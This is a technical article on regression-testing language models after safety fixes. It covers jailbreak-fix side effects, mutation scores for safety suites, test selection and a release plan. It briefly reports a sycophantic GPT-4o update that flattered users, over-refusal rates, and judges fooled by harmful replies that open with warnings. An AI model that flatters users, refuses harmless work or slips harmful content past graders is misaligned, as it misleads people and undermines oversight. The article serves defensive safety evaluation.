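One possible cause is the form of the training examples. Bach and colleagues found that the ordinary examples most damaging to safety often had very short answers, unlike a chat model's usual long replies. A brief refusal could be just as unusual for a model that has learned to reason at length, and training on many of them might teach it to reason less on other questions. This is a guess, but a developer could test it by comparing the effects of training on brief refusals with those of training on refusals that the model reached by reasoning.

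The tax isn't the same for every fix. The one in *At the Edge of Understanding*, which cut Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with jailbreaks from 46% to 7%, lowered the model's MMLU score by only 0.09%. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal activity x as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. It computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b), and then x̂ = Dz

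where W, b and D are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in z gives the strength of one feature, and x̂ is the network's reconstruction of x. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalizes large values in z, which keeps most features at zero.

The researchers ran almost 10,000 jailbreak prompts through Llama and recorded the features active at the last token of each prompt. Successful jailbreaks activated more unusual features than failed ones. They averaged the feature strengths over the failed jailbreaks and trained a LoRA adapter to bring those of the successful jailbreaks close to that average. The training targets were patterns of activity rather than written refusals, which may be why the model's ordinary answers changed so little. Over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 3.5% to 3.0%.

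This is good evidence that a fix can work without a large loss of general knowledge. It is weaker evidence of broad protection, because the 1,988 test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts. The published figures also suggest some new failures. About 914 test prompts (46%) succeeded before the fix, and 90.4% of those failed afterward, which leaves about 88. But 7% of all the test prompts, or about 139, succeeded after the fix. Unless the two figures define success differently, roughly 50 jailbreaks that failed on the original model worked on the repaired one. Some of these may be due to chance, since the same prompt can get different replies.

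### What a broad exam can miss

MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, so a drop of 0.09 percentage points is a net loss of about a dozen correct answers. The model may have lost many more correct answers and gained almost as many new ones, as happened in the Llama update that Echterhoff and colleagues studied.

The overall score also hides damage to a small subject. Computer security accounts for 100 of the questions. If a fix for hacking requests lowered a model's score on that subject from 79% to 25%, the level of guessing, the overall score would fall by only about 0.4 points, though a programmer who used the model to find vulnerabilities would notice a much larger change.

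The toxicity fixes from Arif and colleagues affected general ability unevenly. MMLU scores barely changed on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, but on Aya-23-8B the overall score fell from 50.8% to 43.6%. Aya's computer security score fell from 66% to 52%, while its high school math score fell only from 28.9% to 26.7%. The small drop in math isn't reassuring, because the model was already close to guessing and had little ability to lose.

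General tests can also miss the loss of a skill they don't measure directly. When Bach and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, its accuracy on math problems fell by 32.5 points with plain fine-tuning and by 2.5 points with their method of choosing examples. But the two versions differed by less than two points on each of four general multiple-choice tests, averaged over the stages of training. This was ordinary training rather than a safety fix, but the same tests would be just as likely to miss damage to the model's math from a safety fix.

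Accuracy on clean exam questions is a poor measure of how well a model handles messy requests from real users. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, misspelling 5% of the words in MMLU questions cut Llama's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%. A fix could make a model more sensitive to typos without changing its score on the standard MMLU.

Perplexity, another common check, can make a fix look more damaging than it is. It measures how poorly a reference model predicts a text, and researchers often treat a rise as a loss of quality. In the experiment with three fixes, the perplexity of replies to harmful requests rose from 3.6 to 10.3 after sequential training, and Arif and colleagues interpreted this as a decline in quality. But in their tests on Mistral-7B, replies from a model trained to refuse such requests had a perplexity of 9.3, compared with 2.2 for replies from one that usually complied. The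 rise may just mean that the model was now refusing. A developer should measure the quality of replies to ordinary requests.

After a fix, the developer needs to test the skills closest to the behavior it targets, such as defensive security work after a fix for hacking requests, along with tasks that require long answers or several steps. MMLU is still useful for catching severe damage, like the collapse that Obidov and colleagues saw after fine-tuning on 30 examples.

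### When an update changes everything at once

All these experiments compare versions that differ in a few known ways, whereas a new release from a leading developer usually differs from its predecessor in many ways. OpenAI reports that the alignment improvements in GPT-6 Astra ranged from what went into its pretraining data to how its replies were graded during reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitoring flagged about half as many serious cases of misaligned behavior from Astra as from GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a clear improvement, but the comparison doesn't show which change produced it. If Astra had instead become worse at some task, the same comparison couldn't show that a particular jailbreak fix was the cause.

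To attribute a loss to one fix, the developer needs a control model trained without it. Even then, the measured effect depends on what else is in the update. In the replay experiment on Mistral, adding stored replies to plain task training cut harmful answers by 68.6 points, from 69.6% to 1.0%. Adding them to training that already included distillation cut harmful answers by only 39.6 points, from 46.7% to 7.1%.

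Losses of ability can combine in the same way: two changes that are harmless alone can do damage together. Testing every combination of ten changes would require training 1,024 (2¹⁰) models. That is feasible only with small models, if at all, and the results may not hold for a large one. For a full release, the practical choice is to save a copy of the model before and after each major stage of training and run the same tests on every copy. This shows at which stage a skill or an earlier fix was lost, so the developer can run controlled comparisons on that stage alone.

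## Mutation adequacy: whether a safety test suite would notice a defect

Running the same tests on every saved copy of a model only helps if the tests can detect the damage. If a safety suite shows no new failures after a fix, either the fix broke nothing or the suite has no test for what it broke. Mutation testing helps a developer judge how likely the second explanation is by planting defects, running the suite, and counting how many it detects.

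### Planting defects in ordinary programs

The method comes from ordinary software testing, and *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) sets out the reasoning behind it. For example, a shop's program might give free shipping on orders of at least $50. A tester plants a defect by changing "at least 50" to "more than 50". Test orders of $20 and $80 get the same result from both versions, so they miss the defect. An order of exactly $50 would reveal it, so the tester knows to add that test.

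Testers call each altered program a mutant. Some alterations have no effect. If every order is a whole number of dollars, "more than 49" means the same as "at least 50", and no test could tell the two versions apart. The mutation score leaves such cases out:

mutation score = defects detected / (defects planted − defects that change no behavior)

No general method can identify every harmless alteration. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) showed in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation to Test the Functional Correctness of Programs* that automatically generating tests for all the others would also require deciding whether two programs always behave alike, which is impossible for most programming languages. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* that harmless alterations are usually rare enough that researchers leave them in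 the count.

Mutation testing relies on two assumptions. The first, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that programmers write code that is correct or nearly correct, which makes small planted defects resemble real mistakes. The second, the coupling effect, is that tests that detect small defects also tend to detect larger ones. Evidence from ordinary software supports both fairly well. At Google, for example, engineers found that tests written to detect planted defects also caught real bugs.

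Jailbreak researchers often use "mutation" in a different sense. Moshood and colleagues, for example, use it for edits to a prompt, such as swapping in a synonym. Editing prompts produces new tests, whereas in mutation adequacy the tester alters the model to measure how good the existing tests are.

### Planting defects in neural networks

In *DeepMutation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) adapted the method to image classifiers. They planted defects in the training data (for example, by deleting or mislabeling images), in the training program, or directly in the weights of a trained network. They discarded defective networks that made too many errors, since any test set would detect those.

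The usual score didn't work well, because a large test set nearly always contains at least one image that a defective network gets wrong. Ma and colleagues therefore counted how many classes of image were affected:

score = total affected classes across all defective networks / (number of defective networks × number of classes)

A class counts as affected if the defective network misclassifies at least one test image of that class that the original network classified correctly. If a test set reveals such errors for four of the ten digits in one defective handwriting-recognition network and eight in another, it scores 12/20, or 60%.

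This method compares single networks, so it can mistake the randomness of training for a defect. Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, used a statistical rule instead. They trained 20 copies of the original network and 20 of the defective one, and counted the defect as detected if the copies' accuracy on the test set met two conditions:

- A difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05).
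- The difference between the two averages was at least half the standard deviation among copies (Cohen's d ≥ 0.5).

With 20 copies of each, a standard t-test reaches p < 0.05 only when d is about 0.64 or more, so the condition on d adds nothing. It starts to matter at a little over 30 copies of each, when a difference of less than half a standard deviation can be statistically significant.

Humbatova and colleagues took their defects from records of real faults in machine-learning projects. As a practical way to exclude defects that change nothing, they counted only those they could detect using the training data, because a network is most sensitive to the data it was trained on. In their example, deleting anywhere from 5% to 99% of the training examples is detectable with the training data, but only deletions of 25% or more are detectable with the test set. The test set therefore covers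 74 of the 94 percentage points in the detectable range, which gives a score of 79%.

Even with 20 copies, whether the tests count as detecting a small defect depends on which copies the tester happens to train. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022) deleted several different amounts of data and trained 200 copies of a digit classifier for each amount. They then repeatedly drew 20 defective and 20 normal copies and applied DeepCrime's rule.

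| Training data deleted | Comparisons that detected a defect |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

The 6% in the top row is a false-alarm rate, close to what a 5% threshold should produce. For the middle rows, two testers with the same test set would often reach opposite verdicts. Tambon and colleagues recommend estimating the probability of detection instead of giving a yes or no.

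### A version for safety suites

No published study seems to apply mutation adequacy to a safety test suite, so the version described here is a proposal. Two recent projects are similar. *Mubric* (2026) plants defects in answers to check whether a grading rubric scores the flawed answers lower, and *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) plants them in cases that a language model audits. Neither plants defects in a model to judge a test suite.

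A developer could test a safety suite by running it on deliberately defective models, made either by repeating the safety training without one attack family, such as role-play, or by undoing one earlier fix. The developer would also train control models with nothing left out, using the same amount of data, and run the suite on those too. A defect counts as detected if the suite's results would have stopped the release.

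The developer has to choose the rule for stopping a release before seeing the results, and test it by comparing control models with one another. A suite that raises an alarm for every model would get a perfect score for detecting planted defects. This can easily happen by accident. If a suite covers 40 attack families and the developer applies a 5% threshold to each, an undamaged model has about an 87% chance of triggering at least one alarm, assuming the families vary independently.

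For each defect the suite misses, the developer has to check whether the model's behavior changed. Following DeepCrime, they can try the attacks that were left out of training. If the model resists these as well as the control does, the defect probably changed nothing that matters. This may be common, because training on one kind of request can protect against others. In Obidov and colleagues' experiment, a defense trained only on plain harmful requests also stopped most attacks that used repeated rewording.

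If a developer makes 20 defective models, three of which behave like the original, and the suite detects 11 of the other 17, the mutation score is 11/17, or 65%. If those three behaved differently and the developer had wrongly excluded them, the true score would be 11/20, or 55%.

The six missed defects are more useful than the score, because each one points to something the developer can repair:

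| Planted defect | Why the suite missed it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No training on less common languages | Every test prompt is in English | Add checked translations |
| No training on long conversations | Every test is a single message | Add longer conversations |
| Fix for encoded requests undone | Only three prompts are encoded | Add more encoded prompts |
| Fix for over-refusal undone | The suite has no harmless prompts | Add harmless look-alikes |
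| Fix for role-play undone | The developer checks only the overall failure rate | Set a limit for each family |
| No training on persuasive rewordings | The judge passes harmful replies that open with a warning | Correct the judge |

Adding prompts would not have helped the suite detect the role-play and persuasion defects. It already contained prompts that produced harmful answers, but the developer's rule or the judge failed to flag those answers. Counting the prompts in each attack family would not have revealed either problem.

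*DeepMetis* (2021) automates part of this repair for neural networks by generating test inputs aimed at the defects that a test set missed. According to *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), Meta uses a similar method for ordinary software on an industrial scale. Its system plants a few defects related to a particular concern, filters out those that don't change the program's behavior, and writes tests to detect the rest. A safety team could use the same approach, since it also cares about a short list of failures.

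After all six repairs, the score would be 17/17, but this would be weak evidence that the suite catches other defects, because the developer designed the repairs to catch these. To measure the improvement, the developer needs a new set of planted defects that were not used to design the repairs.

### Whether planted defects resemble real regressions

A high score is reassuring only if real regressions are about as easy to detect as the planted defects. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) tested this on 86 real faults in small neural networks. It used two measures to compare the test inputs that revealed each real fault with those that revealed planted ones.

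Suppose a real regression makes a model fail 40 prompts it used to pass, a planted defect makes it fail 20, and 12 prompts are on both lists. Coupling strength is the share of the planted defect's failures that the real regression also causes, 12/20 or 0.6. Overlap is the number of shared failures divided by the number of prompts on either list, 12/48 or 0.25. Ahmed and colleagues calculated these measures from the probability that each input reveals the fault, rather than from whole-number counts, because results varied between training runs.

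These invented figures roughly match the typical values for the most realistic kinds of planted defect in the study. Defects planted before training resembled real faults more closely than changes to finished weights did, with higher typical coupling strength for 56 of the 86 faults and higher overlap for 64. Even for the most realistic kinds, about three quarters of the failures across the two lists typically appeared on only one.

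These results give mixed support for the safety version. Leaving out an attack family changes the training data before training, and defects planted at that stage were more realistic. But planted defects were least realistic for the 19 real faults that came from bad data, with overlap below 0.4. All of these networks were small classifiers, so the figures may be quite different for language models.

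Many real safety regressions also come from training that developers added rather than training they left out. Fraser and colleagues made models less safe by training them on ordinary questions, and in Arif and colleagues' experiment, later fixes erased most of an earlier one. A realistic set of planted defects should therefore include models with extra training on harmless data and models with a badly balanced new fix.

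Copying real failures may make planted defects more realistic. Wang and colleagues trained language models to plant bugs in Java programs, using examples based on real bugs. They then compared the tests that failed on a planted bug with those that failed on the real one. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average rose from 0.26 with an earlier method to 0.38. A safety team could also use real defects by running its current suite on past model versions that turned out to have a regression, if it has kept their weights.

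### Whether the two assumptions hold for learned weights

Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, so the competent programmer hypothesis has no direct counterpart for models. A small change to the training data can alter every weight. In *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, Panichella and Liem (2021) question how well both this hypothesis and the coupling effect carry over to machine learning. For a safety fix, the nearest equivalent is the assumption that the new model is a good earlier version plus a limited amount of training. This assumption is reasonable for a single fix but much less so for a major release.

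The coupling effect is also doubtful, for a reason found in the early theory. Budd and colleagues proved a version of it for decision tables, which list the actions a program takes under each combination of yes-or-no conditions. They showed that tests that detect certain changes to single entries also distinguish the table from every other table with the same conditions and actions. The proof requires each rule in the table to lead to different actions, so that the program's output is enough to identify the rule it applied. Without that requirement, they found two different tables that gave the same results on a set of tests that detected every planted defect.

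A safety-trained model doesn't meet this requirement, because it can give the same refusal for many reasons. It might refuse a role-play attack because it detects the harm or because it has learned to treat all role-play as harmful, and the reply may look the same. The proof doesn't apply to language models in any case, but it shows why a suite that records only whether the model refuses could miss a large change in what determines those refusals.

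Two defects can also hide each other. If an update undoes the role-play fix, the success rate of role-play attacks might rise from 4% to 20%. If the same update also makes the model refuse four fifths of all requests at random, the rate falls back to 4%. A suite of only harmful prompts would detect the lost fix if it were the only defect, but would miss the combination. Adding harmless prompts would reveal the excessive refusals but not the lost fix. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, the auditor's detection rate differed between cases with one planted defect and matched cases with two. A safety team should therefore also plant some defects in pairs.

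### Suite size and mutation score

Developers often describe a safety suite by its number of prompts, but that number may be a poor measure of its quality. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 language models write 101,123 tests for Java code with known bugs. Across random combinations of the resulting test suites, the correlation between the average number of tests and the mutation score was only 0.03.

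Redundant tests are one likely reason that larger suites aren't always better. In *MIST-RL*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 20 tests for each of a set of programming problems, and the first five provided over 85% of the mutation score. They then trained a model by rewarding each test that detected something earlier tests had missed. On one benchmark, it wrote 6.1 tests per problem, which detected 74% of planted defects, while a model trained to write many tests wrote 7.6, which detected 46%. Similarly, a thousand rewordings of one role-play attack might detect no more planted defects than fifty would.

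Adding prompts to a safety suite can still be useful. Earlier studies of mostly human-written tests found that larger suites scored higher. Zhao and colleagues think their results differ because the earlier researchers built larger suites by drawing more tests from a shared pool, so each extra test could cover something new. In their own study, each suite was written for one piece of code, and complicated code probably needed more tests. Adding prompts to an existing safety suite is closer to what the earlier studies did. Safety tests, unlike most Java tests, also have random results, so more prompts make a small rise in failures easier to detect.

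The study also compared mutation scores with the detection of real bugs. The correlation was 0.86 when each model's tests counted as one data point, but there were only 13 points, and some models supplied two, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Among suites written by the same model, the correlation was weak. If safety suites behave similarly, the mutation score could help a developer choose between suites from very different sources, but a rise of a few points after editing one suite would be little evidence that it catches more real defects.

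These results apply only when the original code is correct. Mutation testing measures whether tests that pass on the original fail on a damaged version, so Zhao and colleagues consider it inapplicable to finding existing bugs. Similarly, a safety suite could detect every planted defect and still contain no example of a jailbreak that has always worked on the model. The mutation score therefore helps developers catch regressions, but they still need red teams to find unknown attacks.

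### The cost of retraining

Training 20 copies of each model, as DeepCrime does, would take 420 runs for 20 planted defects and one control. If the suite has 1,000 prompts and the developer samples ten replies to each from every copy, the judge has to score 4.2 million replies. Using five copies, as Ahmed and colleagues did, would cut this to 105 runs and about a million replies. But a difference would then have to be about 1.5 standard deviations to be statistically significant, compared with 0.64 for 20 copies, so many moderate defects would look undetectable.

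Ahmed and colleagues cite measurements by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues (2024), who found that changing the weights directly took about 150 times less time than planting defects before training. However, the resulting defects are less realistic. If a developer has stored each fix as a separate adapter, detaching one undoes that fix without retraining. But later adapters may have come to depend on it, so the result can differ from a model that never had the fix.

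A developer of a very large model would probably have to plant the defects in a smaller one. The score might not hold for the large model, because protection against one family of attacks may extend to other families differently in a larger model. But the suite would need several of the repairs in the example whatever the model's size. A suite with no harmless prompts can't detect over-refusal in any model, and a judge that passes harmful replies because they open with a warning will make the same mistake when a larger model writes them.

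## Regression-test selection: which tests to run again after a fix

A safety suite that catches most planted defects may be too large to run after every small fix. With 20,000 prompts and ten replies to each, one run produces 200,000 replies for the judge to score. Programmers have long had the same problem with ordinary software, and many use regression-test selection, which means choosing which existing tests to rerun after a change.

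### Safe selection in ordinary software

In *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques*, Rothermel and Harrold (1996) call a selection method safe if it includes every test whose output the change affects. Under certain conditions, a safe method never leaves out a test that would reveal a fault in the changed program.

A small library's program shows how this can work. It has three functions (named blocks of code), which find a member's record, renew a loan and charge a fine. The programmer runs each test on the old program and records which functions it uses:

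| Test | Find member | Renew loan | Charge fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unknown member | Yes | No | No |
| 2. Ordinary renewal | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. Renewal of a reserved book | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. Return of a late book | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5. Renewal of a late book | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the programmer then edits the code that charges fines, only tests 4 and 5 need to run again. The other three run the same steps as before, so they must produce the same output. But if the programmer edits the code that finds a member, all five tests have to run again, because they all use that code.

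This reasoning depends on three conditions. The old program must have passed every test. The programmer must be able to tell which tests are out of date, since the change may deliberately alter some outputs. Only the code can differ between the two runs, a condition Rothermel and Harrold call controlled regression testing.

Rothermel and Harrold automated the method in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (1997), using a finer map that records each step from one statement to the next. Their version selected 55.6% of the tests on average for seven programs of 141 to 512 lines. For a program of 49,316 lines, it selected 4.8% and cut total testing time by 82% to 93%, probably because a typical test runs a smaller share of a large program.

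Most of the selected tests may still reveal no fault. In one case, 4,658 of 5,542 tests ran the changed code, but only three revealed the fault. A single test picked at random from those that ran the changed code would have had a 0.06% chance of revealing it.

### Why safe selection fails for fine-tuning

To use safe selection on a language model, a developer would need a map from weights to the test prompts that use them. In a standard model, every prompt uses the same weights, so changing any weight means running the whole test suite again.

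Most replies may stay the same after a small change to the weights, but the developer can't prove which ones without running the prompts. Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem. No general procedure can identify exactly which tests will give a different output, so Rothermel and Harrold select every test that runs changed code. This saves time only when some tests don't run the changed code.

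The other conditions aren't met either, because no model passes every test in a serious jailbreak suite and two runs of the same model can differ. Larsen found such differences even at temperature 0. Rothermel and Harrold had already listed programs with unpredictable outputs as an obstacle to controlled testing.

Many fixes are small, such as LoRA adapters, but the model still applies them to every prompt. The term an adapter adds, BAa, is guaranteed to be zero only if the incoming activation a contains none of the patterns that A responds to. If A has eight rows and 4,096 columns, a random a has on average 8/4,096, or about 0.2%, of its squared length along those patterns. The effect may be tiny, but later layers can amplify it.

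Editing a single layer has the same problem, because every prompt passes through that layer. A fix can affect other behavior even when the model's weights are frozen. Arif and colleagues trained only prefixes added to a frozen model, and later fixes still erased most of the first one.

Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their weights for each token, choosing among parts called experts. A developer who edited a single expert would rarely be able to skip many tests by rerunning only the prompts that use it. If each token used 8 of 128 experts in a layer, chosen evenly and independently, the chance that a 200-token prompt avoided a particular expert would be (15/16)^200, or about one in 400,000. Real models don't choose experts evenly, so some experts may be easier to avoid, but ordinary fine-tuning also changes weights that all tokens share.

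Safe selection works for some fixes outside the model. If the developer adds a filter, they can run it on all the stored prompts and replies, then examine only the cases it blocks. They can also attach an adapter only for prompts that a separate program flags, so all other prompts still go through the old weights.

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a region around the current weights in which an average score, such as the error rate on an old task, provably stays within a limit. If an update would take the weights outside the region, they move them back inside. The developer then doesn't need to measure that score again, whatever data the update used.

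This guarantee covers only the properties that the developer chose beforehand, and an average can stay within its limit while individual prompts get worse. The researchers tested the method on much simpler problems than chatbot safety, such as recognizing images and classifying hate speech. They write that models without such guarantees require a complete re-evaluation after each update if they are used in safety-critical settings.

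### Predicting which tests will fail

Without a guarantee, a developer can still estimate which tests are most likely to fail and run those first. In 2019, Facebook published a method for this called predictive test selection. It learned from a large record of past test results which tests tended to fail after which code changes. The method halved the computing needed to test changes while reporting more than 95% of individual test failures and more than 99.9% of faulty changes.

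The second figure is higher because a faulty change often breaks several tests, and one reported failure is enough to catch it. If a method independently missed each failure 5% of the time, it would miss all three failures from a change that broke three tests only about once in 8,000 cases. This helps a safety team less, because each missed failure could be a different kind of harmful answer that goes unrepaired.

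Model developers also have much less history to learn from. After 20 updates, they have only 20 examples of what an update can break, however many prompts they ran each time, so they would probably have to start with simple rules. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) notes that in ordinary software, how often a test has failed before is an effective guide by itself. The equivalent for safety is to rerun prompts that earlier updates broke.

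Attack family and closeness to the fix's training data are other plausible signals. A developer who trains on role-play attacks has good reason to rerun other role-play attacks, along with harmless role-play that the model might now refuse. Severity matters too, though it doesn't make a failure more likely. A simple way to combine these considerations is

priority = estimated chance of a new failure × severity / cost of the test

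Suppose a prompt asking for a cruel joke has a 10% chance of newly failing and a severity of 1, while one asking for weapon instructions has a 0.5% chance and a severity of 100. If both tests take the same resources to run, multiplying chance by severity gives priorities of 0.1 and 0.5, so the developer should run the weapon prompt first.

Signals from the models themselves save less time. Sheng and Lu calculated theirs from the models' behavior on each test question, so the developer has to run at least one version of the model on the question first. This could reduce human checking but wouldn't save much computing. Combining several signals rarely did better than using the best one, and the old model's uncertainty didn't fully explain which answers broke.

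In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) divide a test suite into groups of similar tests that the old version mostly passed or mostly failed. They run a few tests from every group on the new version, use its behavior to estimate which groups it does worse on than the old version, and test those groups first. This found the groups that had become worse earlier than a random order did, for every dataset and testing budget they tried.

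Their tests involved AI agents repairing software, and the predictions used information about how an agent worked, such as how it moved between reading, editing and testing code. A jailbreak test would need different signals. Sampling every group first is still a good idea for safety suites, because it doesn't require the developer to know where the damage is.

### Regressions far from the fix

Running only tests close to the fix would miss some of the worst regressions. For example, training on everyday questions weakened the refusals of Fraser and colleagues' models, and retesting the models on more everyday questions would not have revealed this.

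Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *ReCatcher*, found a similar problem in code generation. Their tool has two models write Python programs for the same tasks, ten times each, and compares the results for correctness, code quality and speed. The models are now old. One was a version of CodeLlama that had been fine-tuned on exercises in another programming language, Kotlin. The table shows changes in percentage points, and a rise in either of the last two columns is a regression:

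| Update | Test set | Correct programs | Syntax errors | Missing imports or declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, fine-tuned on Kotlin | HumanEval+ | +2.0 | +12.9 | +1.9 |
| CodeLlama, fine-tuned on Kotlin | BigCodeBench | +3.4 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | HumanEval+ | +4.2 | +0.1 | +10.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | BigCodeBench | −12.2 | +2.6 | +51.6 |

Retesting only Kotlin, or checking only whether more programs were correct, would have missed the new syntax errors in Python. The choice of Python test also mattered, because the errors barely increased on BigCodeBench. GPT-4o became better at writing correct programs on one of the two Python test sets but not on the other.

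Abbassi and colleagues also report an 80% regression in execution time for GPT-4o mini compared with GPT-4o. Their method counts the tasks on which the new model's code was significantly slower, so the figure means that GPT-4o mini wrote slower code on about 80% of HumanEval+ tasks. It doesn't measure how much slower the code was.

An earlier study found that even very stable answers can become wrong after an update. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) tested five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 on recognizing toxic comments, treating each change from an older model to a newer one as an update. Accuracy fell for 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update, and 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong. In 63.8% of these regressions, the model had given the same answer in all 20 runs. Retesting only cases where the model's answers varied would therefore have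 missed most of the regressions.

The regressions were also unevenly spread. In a set of discussions from the code-sharing site GitHub, 42.5% were toxic, but toxic discussions accounted for 90% of the regressions. One update lowered average accuracy on this set by about 17 percentage points while raising it by about 12 on a set of general comments. The researchers recommend comparing scores for groups of related cases, because single answers change too often and an overall average hides differences between groups.

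The size of an update offers some guidance on what to retest, but a small version number isn't a good enough reason to skip tests. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined the effect of switching to a newer model for judging search results. Major updates caused severe regressions, while moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash caused a regression rate of only 2.3% with one grading method. With another method, minor updates were much less stable.

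Running a random sample of tests can catch regressions far from the fix. Suppose an update breaks 100 of 10,000 tests, 60 of them among the 1,000 tests closest to the fix and 40 among the rest. Running only the closest 1,000 takes a tenth of the work of running them all, but misses the other 40 failures. If the developer also runs 500 of the remaining 9,000 tests at random, the chance of finding at least one of those 40 is about 90%. The developer can also use the random sample to estimate the failure rate among all 9,000, which a hand-picked selection wouldn't allow.

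The distance study that Wang proposed could help decide how many tests to take near the fix and how many far away.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

A model that fails none of n independent prompts could still have a true failure rate above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate, which is about 3/n. With 300 prompts, the limit is about 1%.

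The 300 prompts have to be independent and typical of the attacks the developer is worried about. If they consist of 60 attacks in five wordings each, and all five wordings always succeed or fail together, the developer has only 60 independent results and the limit is about 5%. If the 300 prompts are split evenly among ten attack families, each family has 30 prompts and its own limit is about 10%. Bringing every family's limit to 1% takes about 3,000 prompts in total.

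Detecting a change takes more data, because both versions' results are uncertain. Let p₁ and p₂ be the old and new failure rates. The usual formula for the number of prompts per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (80% power). For a rise from 2% to 5%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585 prompts per version.

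Testing ten families takes ten times as many prompts. It also requires a stricter threshold, because ten comparisons, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm when the model hasn't changed. Lowering the rate to 0.5% per family keeps the overall chance below 5%, but the developer must then replace 1.96 with 2.81 in the formula.

| Rise in failure rate | One family | Ten families | Ten families, stricter threshold |
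|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | 134 | 1,340 | 2,280 |
| 2% to 5% | 585 | 5,850 | 9,930 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,820 | 38,200 | 64,800 |

These counts are prompts per version. A developer who applied the stricter threshold but kept 585 prompts per family would detect a rise from 2% to 5% only about half the time. Detecting small rises takes many prompts, so a suite with a few dozen per family can detect only large ones.

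Running the same prompts on the model before and after the fix, then comparing the results with McNemar's test, usually reduces the number of prompts needed. Reusing saved replies from the old model avoids running it again.

### When no test covers the failure

Selecting tests doesn't help if the suite has none for the behavior that went wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. In April 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It started withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release.

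The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

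Running every existing test again would not have changed those results. Running the tests on a deliberately sycophantic model, as a mutation score requires, could have exposed the gap, but only if somebody had thought of that defect. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that problems with a model's behavior could block a launch even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also concluded that it should not treat any launch as small.

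Jailbreaks add a further difficulty, because passing a fixed set of old attacks is weak evidence about attackers who adapt to the fix.

### A release test plan

The following plan combines findings from research on test selection, noise, over-refusal and forgetting, but nobody has tested it as a whole. The numbers assume ten attack families, each with a failure rate of about 2% before the fix, and should change with the model and the risks.

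1. Before training, write down the rule for blocking a release. Choose the judge, and keep the same version of it throughout. Save the old model and its replies, and train a control model on the same amount of harmless data.

2. Run a small permanent set of tests on every candidate, including attacks that earlier fixes stopped, the most dangerous requests and prompts that earlier updates broke. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen set of this kind, which runs automatically whenever the model or its prompt templates change. It checks for problems such as weaker refusals without requiring the same wording as before.

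3. Run 1,000 prompts on both versions for the attack family that the fix targets, and another 1,000 for the most dangerous family. Run 230 for each of the other eight. If the new model fails at least three more prompts than the old one in any of those eight, test that family again with 1,000 new prompts. An unchanged family will need this second test about one time in five, and a family whose failure rate has risen to 5% will need it nearly nine times in ten. The whole step takes about 5,400 prompts per version if nothing has changed, compared with about 10,000 for testing every family fully.

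4. Measure refusals on harmless prompts that resemble the attacks and on 100,000 recorded everyday requests. Test the skills closest to the fix, such as defensive security work after a fix for hacking requests.

5. Run 500 tests chosen at random from the rest of the suite, whatever the developer expects the fix to affect.

6. Repeat each new failure on a dangerous request ten times on both versions. Have people read the replies, and compare confirmed failures with the control model to see whether the attack examples caused them.

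7. Give a red team equal time to attack the old and new models, and let it change its methods as it learns. Include attack families that the fix's training data left out.

8. Apply the release rule. *GRASP* (2026), a system that revises the written skills of an AI agent, accepts a revision only if it fixes more cases than it breaks and keeps the number of broken cases within a set limit. A safety team could set a separate limit for each attack family and for over-refusal, and allow no confirmed new failures on the most dangerous requests. Expert testers should be able to delay the release even if every score looks good.

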